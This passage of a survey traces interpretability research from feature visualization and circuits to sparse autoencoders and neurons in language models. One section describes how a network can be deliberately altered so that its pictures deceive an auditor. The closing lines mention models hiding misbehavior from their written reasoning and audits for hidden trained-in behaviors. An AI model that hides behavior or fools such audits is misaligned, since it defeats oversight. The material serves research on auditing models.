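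In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined jitter with small random rotations and changes of size. They also adjusted the strengths of the image's Fourier components, the waves that add up to the image, rather than its pixel values, and scaled those strengths to favor coarse waves. If the program multiplies the strength of a wave of frequency f by 1/f before drawing it, the gradient for that strength is also multiplied by 1/f. A step of plain gradient ascent then changes the wave in the image by 1/f² as much as it would without the scaling, so a wave with ten times the frequency grows 100 times more slowly. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the unit's activation depends on it strongly.

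The later paper *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a method that builds the image from waves, fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of natural images, and adjusts only the positions of its peaks.

### DeepDream

DeepDream, which Google researchers released in 2015, applies the same ascent to a whole layer instead of one unit, often starting from a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi call a closely related procedure caricaturization. If aᵢ(x₀) is the activation of unit i for the original photograph x₀, their version looks for an image x that maximizes

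Σᵢ aᵢ(x₀) · aᵢ(x).

Units that respond strongly to the photograph have the largest weights in this sum, so the ascent exaggerates whatever they detect. If a cloud slightly excites units for a dog's face, the cloud becomes more like a dog's face with every step. The result indicates what kinds of pattern a layer detects, but it is poor evidence about any one unit, because many units change the image at once and the photograph determines which ones.

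### Learned image generators

Smoothness and jitter improve small areas of a picture but don't produce a coherent whole. An image for "bell pepper" often contains several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a second network, a generator G, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. They had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in layer 6 of Caffe's AlexNet, and to make its images hard for another network to distinguish from real ones. The ascent then adjusts the list h instead of the pixels:

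h* = argmax a(G(h)) − R(h),

where R keeps the numbers in h within a normal range. Because the search covers only images that the generator can draw, a small change to h alters many pixels together.

The generator's pictures had more natural colors and more realistic shapes than those from earlier methods, but this realism makes them harder to interpret in one respect. If an earlier method produced scattered pieces of pepper, the network might detect only shiny green skin, or adjusting pixels separately might rarely assemble a whole object. A complete pepper from the generator doesn't show which explanation is right, because the generator learned from photographs what complete objects look like and could have added the shape itself.

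Pictures made with simpler constraints provide better evidence of what the network has learned. Some of the beetle images generated by Yosinski and colleagues have coherent structure across more than 100 pixels. Blurring and decay could not have created that structure, so at least some information about whole objects must come from the network.

### One picture for a unit with several preferences

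A synthesized image depends on the constraint used to generate it, rather than on a particular photograph as a deconvnet picture does. Researchers usually chose the constraint because its results looked good. Yosinski and colleagues' four settings produced noticeably different gorilla images for the same output unit, some with fine texture and others with only sparse outlines.

Both methods can also miss part of what a unit detects. One layer-5 unit in Yosinski and colleagues' network responded most strongly to dogs' faces but also to flowers. The nine photographs that excited it most all showed dogs, so deconvnet pictures made from those photographs contained no flowers. The synthesized images partly revealed the flowers.

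In other cases, the ascent produces the same image from every starting point. Researchers have tried to increase variety by starting from the average of a group of similar photographs, by adding noise at each step, or by rewarding differences between several images generated for the same unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that the last approach requires someone to decide how different the images should be. The 2016 generator's images also had limited variety and closely resembled the nine photographs that excited each unit most.

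Starting from different images can also show what a unit's response does not depend on. For one unit in a later network, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained what look like four versions of a vehicle's wheel. They did not choose units for being easy to interpret, and they found that many of the images generated for the middle layers had no clear meaning.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

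If a synthesized image shows what a unit detects, people who have studied the image should be able to predict which photographs excite the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with feature maps from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a map and nine that it responded to least. These were either photographs or images synthesized with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the map more.

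With synthetic references, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials. With photographs they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than laypeople, and participants did not do significantly better on units that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones.

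The comparison may favor photographs over synthetic images, because participants could match one photograph to another by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to photographs. That is a fair reason to test on photographs, but the test doesn't show whether participants knew which part of an image the unit responded to. For example, all nine reference photographs might show dogs' faces when the unit detects only eyes. Supporters of synthetic images expected them to work better than photographs in such cases.

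Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test for this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image.

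| Test | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, choosing between two photographs | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), choosing between two covered copies | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped slightly, but no more than photographs did. Mixing the two, or blurring all but the most important area of the photographs, made no significant difference. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, without considering the unit, would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, the square had a fixed size and may often have been too large to separate an eye from the rest of a face.

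Most of this evidence came from one network, for which Olah and colleagues had tuned their method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) repeated the first kind of test with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Participants who saw photographs answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Those who saw synthetic images did worse in every network for which the researchers made such images. The researchers made none for vision transformers because they considered no existing method sound enough.

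Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary network of the same design. This fits the explanation of the noise, because such training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes spread over many pixels. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve the results, and the newest designs scored below InceptionV1. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose photographs with less extreme activations.

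*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes this kind of test among its measures of a good explanation. It defines an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

By this measure, synthetic images had a utility of about 0.3 in Borowski and colleagues' test and 0.08 in the test with covered copies. The survey also proposes measuring whether an explanation helps people repair a model's errors, which is closer to how Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures. None of the three experiments measured this.

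### Networks with misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's synthesized image can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They began with two output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced at any stage of the ascent, which is an easy distinction. The three feed a circuit that works as follows, where k is a large constant:

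B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = max(0, B + C).

If k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 1 gives E = 1, so B = 0 and C = 8. The new unit A outputs 8, as the feather unit does. An artificial image with F = 1 and D = 5 gives E = 0, so B = 5 and C = 0, and A outputs 5. The gradient then passes only through the donut unit, so gradient ascent produces an image of a donut even though A detects feathers in every photograph.

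Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit such a circuit, which swapped all the pictures in the layer. The network's top-1 accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made a mistake. A small change to the circuit could make a unit's picture show the *Mona Lisa*.

A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthesized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues gave a residual network extra filters whose biases were so negative that they output nothing for photographs and responded only to these extreme activations. The images synthesized for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

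Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately, which could mislead an outside auditor who relies on the pictures. To look for a similar problem in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs of a category and the image synthesized for it. They ranked the activations in each layer and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is the agreement between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different categories. Agreement between the synthesized images and photographs of the same category stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

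They conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes photographs. The result is strong evidence against treating a category's synthesized image as a typical member of that category. It is weaker evidence about the features in the image, because photographs of a category also share backgrounds and lighting, which a good picture of the object could leave out. The test covered only output units, so it doesn't directly apply to images generated for middle-layer units.

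Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on any method based on the inputs that activate a unit most and least. For x between 0 and 1, the functions f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Someone who knows only these extremes can't tell whether the value at 0.5 is high or low. For neural networks in general, they proved that without further knowledge of the unit, no rule is guaranteed to predict its activation better than always guessing the midpoint between its minimum and maximum.

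This describes the worst case. Real units are often more predictable, and participants in Borowski and colleagues' study chose correctly in 82% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthesized images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and combining them with photographs that excite the unit. They add that even this combination can fail, because others have shown how to manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

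## From pictures of features to the study of circuits

Zeiler and Fergus studied a layer one feature map at a time, which is useful only if single units are meaningful on their own. About a month after their paper appeared, Fergus co-wrote another that questioned this assumption.

### Random directions in place of single units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated a layer's outputs for an image x as a list of numbers, φ(x). Finding the image that most excites unit i means solving

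x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced eᵢ with a random list v:

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

Suppose a layer has three units and outputs (3, 0, 1) for a photograph. Multiplying these outputs by the weights (1, 0, 0) and adding the results gives 3, the first unit's output. Using the weights (0.5, −0.7, 0.5) instead gives 2, a score for a mixture of all three units. Such a mixture is a direction in the space of the layer's activations.

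Szegedy and colleagues tried both kinds of search on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet, using images that neither network had trained on. In the digit network, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those that scored highest along one random direction shared a round stroke at the top. AlexNet's results also looked meaningful with both searches. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. They thought inspecting units had done little more than confirm certain intuitions, and listed Zeiler and Fergus's paper among the examples of such work.

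They judged the rows of images by eye and did not measure how often each kind of direction gave a coherent row. Krizhevsky and colleagues' nearest-neighbor searches showed that AlexNet's late layers place photographs of similar objects near one another. The photographs with the highest scores along almost any direction may therefore come from one such group, even if the network makes no use of that direction. This weakens both the claim about random directions and the case for single units, because a coherent set of photographs can't show that a unit is special if a random mixture of units would also have produced one.

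### Counting the units that match a concept

Comparing units with mixtures fairly required a score. In 2014 Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported that object detectors form inside networks trained only to name scenes, but they relied on people to describe what each unit's strongest images had in common. Network Dissection, which David Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses photographs whose pixels already have labels, such as "lamp" or "grass." For each unit, it works as follows:

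1. Run the labeled images through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above that threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labeled with the concept by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
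4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

If a unit marks 300 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 100 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. With 1,000 marked pixels and 1,000 lamp pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to pass.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a direct test of Szegedy and colleagues' claim. The researchers multiplied the outputs of an AlexNet layer by a random rotation matrix Q, turning each unit into a mixture of the original ones. The rotation loses no information, because a next layer with weights W could get the same result by using WQᵀ instead. If meaningful directions were common, the rotated units should have matched concepts about as often as the original ones. In both networks tested, they matched significantly less often. For most concepts,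 a single unit in AlexNet's fifth layer also matched better than the best mixture from the rotated layer.

This is better evidence than rows of pictures, because the score depends on where in each image a unit responds and covers every unit in the layer. It supports a preference for single units but doesn't show that each unit has one meaning. The method can also choose labels only from its list of concepts. The researchers who later catalogued InceptionV1's early units compared such labels with their own and found a unit that best matched "cat" but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

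A match between a unit and a concept still doesn't show that the network uses the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tests this by switching units off. Removing any one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could severely reduce accuracy on particular categories. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extends such interventions to networks that generate pictures of scenes, where changing a unit can add or remove an object. These experiments alter units and measure the effect on the network's output, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had altered the photograph and watched a unit's response.

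### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying the connections as well as the units. They worked at OpenAI, mostly on InceptionV1, and made three claims:

- Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which is often a single unit.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
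- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They called the claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The first claim is compatible with Szegedy and colleagues' result because it allows a feature to be a mixture of units, but it doesn't imply that a random mixture is a feature.

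A companion article sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, such as curve detectors that differ only in angle. The *Distill* item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that 85% of the first layer's filters belong to just two groups, edge detectors and color-contrast detectors, while the fifth layer's units fall into more than a dozen. The family names were working labels. The researchers studied some units for months and others for a few minutes, and they had low confidence in some of the groups.

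For the third claim, universality, Olah and colleagues started from the Gabor filters that AlexNet made familiar. They argued that if every vision network learns these filters in its first layer, similar features might well recur in later layers. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two later networks. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, and can help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They described this evidence as anecdotal. First layers all receive pixels, so their similarity is weaker evidence about deeper layers than Olah and colleagues suggested.

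### A curve detector read from its weights

A printed square of deeper-layer weights is hard to interpret without knowing what its input map detects. Olah and colleagues applied this idea to mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1 in which ten units detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These units get their main inputs from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer below.

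InceptionV1 makes these connections in two steps. It first combines the input maps into a smaller number of channels with 1×1 filters, then applies 5×5 filters to those channels. To get one 5×5 grid for each pair of features, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights:

W[b, a, i, j] = Σₘ B[b, m, i, j] · A[m, a].

Here A[m, a] is the weight from early feature a to channel m, and B[b, m, i, j] is the weight from that channel to curve unit b at row i and column j. The formula leaves out a ReLU between the two steps, so the grid is an approximation.

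When an early detector and a later one have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The following simplified grid connects a detector of small arches to a detector of larger arches.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
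| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a large arch crosses the patch, the early detector outputs 1 at each of the five positions with positive weights, and the sum is 6. A texture made of small arches makes it output 1 at all 25 positions, and the sum is 0. The large-arch detector therefore responds to a single long curve but not to the texture, although both contain small arches.

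A second grid connects it to the early detector for the opposite curve, with negative weights along the arch. Suppose those weights are −1 at the two ends. A bell-shaped line, which bends like an arch in the middle but the other way at both ends, gives 4 from the first grid and −2 from the second. The total is 2, a third of the response to the full arch.

In the real network, the grids also rotate with the preferred angle of the curve unit. The weights can be read the same way deeper in the network. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one set of units for dogs' heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. The weights show that later units add the two sets, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way. A picture of one of these later units would show that it responds to both directions, but not how the network produces that response.

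In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation by setting the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The new network's curve units responded to drawn curves of many radii and angles approximately as the learned ones did. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves in this way, although InceptionV1 also has many small weights whose purpose they didn't explain.

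### What one curve unit responds to

The rebuilt network shows how a curve detector could work, but not whether the original unit detects only curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had already examined that question for one unit, 3b:379, using photographs from across its whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. The unit's input to the ReLU averages about −200, and its output is above zero in just 11% of cases.

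Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve. Nearly all the images that excited the unit strongly were curves. Weak activations were far more common, though, and many of those images seemed to contain no curve. To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 10 in 9% of cases contributes 0.9 to the average output, more than an activation of 500 in 0.1% of cases, which contributes 0.5.

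By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images, and a closer look did reveal faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had marked as having none. But Cammarata, who did all the labeling, is one of the paper's authors, and 45% is a lot to explain this way.

Drawn curves gave cleaner results because the researchers could control the angle, radius and color. The best ones raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Color and brightness made little difference. Angular shapes excited the unit too, but less than rounded ones. Very small changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit is less stable than the phrase "curve detector" suggests.

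To see which earlier features excited the unit in a given photograph, the researchers multiplied each earlier activation by its weight. The unit adds these products and a constant before its ReLU, so each product is exactly what that feature contributed to the sum. The deconvnet carries a signal back through several ReLUs and pooling steps, where it can pick up parts of the photograph that didn't excite the unit. Explaining a unit in terms of the layer directly below avoids this problem, but it requires knowing what the units in that layer detect.

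### Polysemantic units and superposition

Weights are much harder to interpret when a unit responds to several unrelated things. If two connected units each respond to five things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported such units in the fully connected layers of an AlexNet-like network. For one of them, gradient ascent kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The best-known example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

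Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation based on another part of InceptionV1. One layer contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units, and that later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two rarely appear together.

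A small example shows how this could work. Suppose three units detect dogs in poses A, B and C. Each kind of dog gives an output of 1 from its own unit and 0 from the others, while a car gives 1 from all three. Two units in the next layer read the results:

car = max(0, a + b + c − 2)

dog A = max(0, a − b/2 − c/2).

A car gives (1, 1, 1), so the car unit outputs 1 and the dog unit outputs 0. A dog in pose A gives (1, 0, 0), so the car unit outputs 0 and the dog unit outputs 1. With similar units for the other poses, three units could carry four features. The scheme fails when features occur together, because three dogs in the three poses produce the same outputs as one car.

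A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A large layer could therefore hold many more features than it has units, as long as few features are active at once. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that the network needs nonlinear steps to remove the interference between features, as the max function does in the example.

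The number of units with a clear meaning also depends on the network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research on language models, reports that changing the activation function let people quickly interpret 60% of neurons, up from 35%. The researchers warned that the change may also have hidden other features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores its features in superposition, a second network might separate them. A sparse autoencoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

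f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The two terms play the same roles as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding and in the deconvolutional network of 2010, but the data are the activations of a trained network instead of pixels. In the example with dogs and cars, the autoencoder could represent (1, 1, 1) as three dog features, which would add 3 to the second term. It could also use a single car feature of length 1 that points equally toward all three units, with a coefficient of √3, or about 1.73. The penalty therefore favors "car" if cars are common enough for the autoencoder to learn that feature.

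Anthropic (2023) applied the method to a small language model because it argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. It broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features as much easier to interpret.

Gorton (2024) applied autoencoders to InceptionV1's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as inputs. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to clear features. The ten curve units in mixed3b leave gaps in the range of angles they cover. Units that respond to two different orientations help fill these gaps, and the autoencoders found additional curve detectors for the missing angles. Bozoukov later used the same approach to study branches in deeper layers.

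The autoencoder recovered a curve feature that no single unit represents, which supports the view that features can be mixtures of units. However, a clear feature in the autoencoder doesn't prove that the original network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, like saliency maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity related to emotions because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

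### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew much of the case for superposition that he had helped to make. He argues that researchers can mostly study a network's own neurons without first separating them into other features.

The argument about InceptionV1 begins with the car circuit, where no later unit uses the combination of dog units that supposedly stores the car. In the small example, this would mean that no unit computes a + b + c − 2, so the car is not stored at all. Cammarata adds that he knows of no published second circuit of the right kind.

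Second, he disputes the example of the cat and car unit. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020 he and his colleagues ruled out a common feature because the synthesized images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Showing the unit drawings of plain V shapes at various angles, as they did with curves for 3b:379, would be a good way to decide between the two accounts.

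Third, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new one. This is the strongest part of the argument, because if a shortage of units had forced unrelated features together, a network with the same number of units should have the same problem. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range in size, smaller networks had broader units, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car.

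The earlier catalogue partly fits this account, since it described even the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer as messy and suggested that the training methods of the time were the cause. But the new result concerns one family of vision networks, and whether something is "easy to interpret" is still a human judgment.

Cammarata extends the claim to language models. Their neurons can have negative as well as positive outputs, so he considers each sign, or "pole," separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In an earlier project he began at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

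The gap between 1.7% and 90% reflects different models, better tools, and a different idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." He calls this recursive generalization and regards the meanings as branches of one job. Someone who saw only the neuron's strongest examples might call them unrelated. It is similarly unclear whether the curve units in a vision network that respond to two orientations have one job or two. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes.

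Research at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, supports part of the argument by examining what a neuron adds to a language model's internal state as well as what activates it. A neuron with activation a adds a · w, where w is a fixed list of numbers, so every contribution points along w or directly opposite to it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

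In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Facts, however, are spread over many neurons, and changing the model's answer usually requires altering several of them, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. The results are consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but they show that such a neuron may still have a single effect.

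Others had begun returning to neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. After the essay, Goodfire published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to summarize briefly.

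They measured sparsity in one model, which has 4,096 neurons available in each layer for each token (a short piece of text that the model processes as a unit). Keeping only the 320 most active neurons raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore sparser in proportion but has more neurons to explain for each token. These measurements do not show whether a neuron has one meaning.

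Other critics doubt that the findings go far enough to matter. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's objection could hold even if individual neurons are clear, because someone could know what every part of a circuit detects without knowing how millions of parts together produce an answer.

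The case against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1, where Cammarata rechecked the original examples and changed the network's design while keeping its size fixed. For language models, the evidence shows that many neurons are easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023, but not that autoencoder features are unnecessary. Gorton's additional curve detectors suggest that these features are sometimes needed, even in a vision network.

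### How direct the descent is

The circuits papers cite the early visualizations. *Curve Detectors* traces the first hint of curve detectors to figures in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper. Olah and colleagues cite the same paper in a long list of visualization research, without singling it out. They also cite AlexNet, Erhan and colleagues' synthesized images, Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, Zhou's object detectors and Network Dissection.

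Many of the people behind the early work also had a part in the circuits work. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the one on random directions, whose other authors included Fergus and Dumitru Erhan. Christian Szegedy and Erhan then helped design InceptionV1, the main network studied in the circuits work. Olah and colleagues thank Sutskever, Szegedy, Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and Bruno Olshausen for their comments or support. Olshausen's sparse coding had produced Gabor-like filters in 1996.

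The circuits researchers still studied individual units and used the photographs that excite each unit most as evidence, but they replaced the deconvnet with images synthesized by gradient ascent, a technique that goes back to Erhan and colleagues. They say that all their research on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alexander Mordvintsev, one of the creators of DeepDream. The random mixtures of 2013 also remained in use as a control, and Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions.

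Even the practice of studying a neuron through the examples that activate it most strongly has a source in visual neuroscience. Olah and colleagues describe it as a classic method of that field, along with drawn stimuli and tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as a stimulus gradually changes. They cite Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats and thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for challenging them in 2019 for not using tuning curves. They took their search for recurring patterns of connection from systems biology, which studies similar patterns in networks of genes.

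The idea that a feature can be a mixture of units is older than AlexNet or the deconvnet. Arora and colleagues trace it to Paul Smolensky's work in 1986. Neuroscientists had found population codes, in which many cells together represent one quantity, especially in the part of the brain that controls movement. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed to word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, in which directions represent relationships between meanings.

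Circuits researchers also read the weights between deep features, which let them make predictions that an experiment can refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing one of its weights will do, which a description of nine photographs doesn't allow.

Safety also became a reason to study how neural networks work. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know why convolutional networks worked so well and how to improve them. When Nelson Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits approach to language models in 2021, they hoped it would explain existing safety problems and help anticipate new ones (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. It now concentrates on problems such as tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and catching misbehavior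 that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

This is closer to how Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures, since they too looked inside a particular network to find its faults. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that had been deliberately trained into a model. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.
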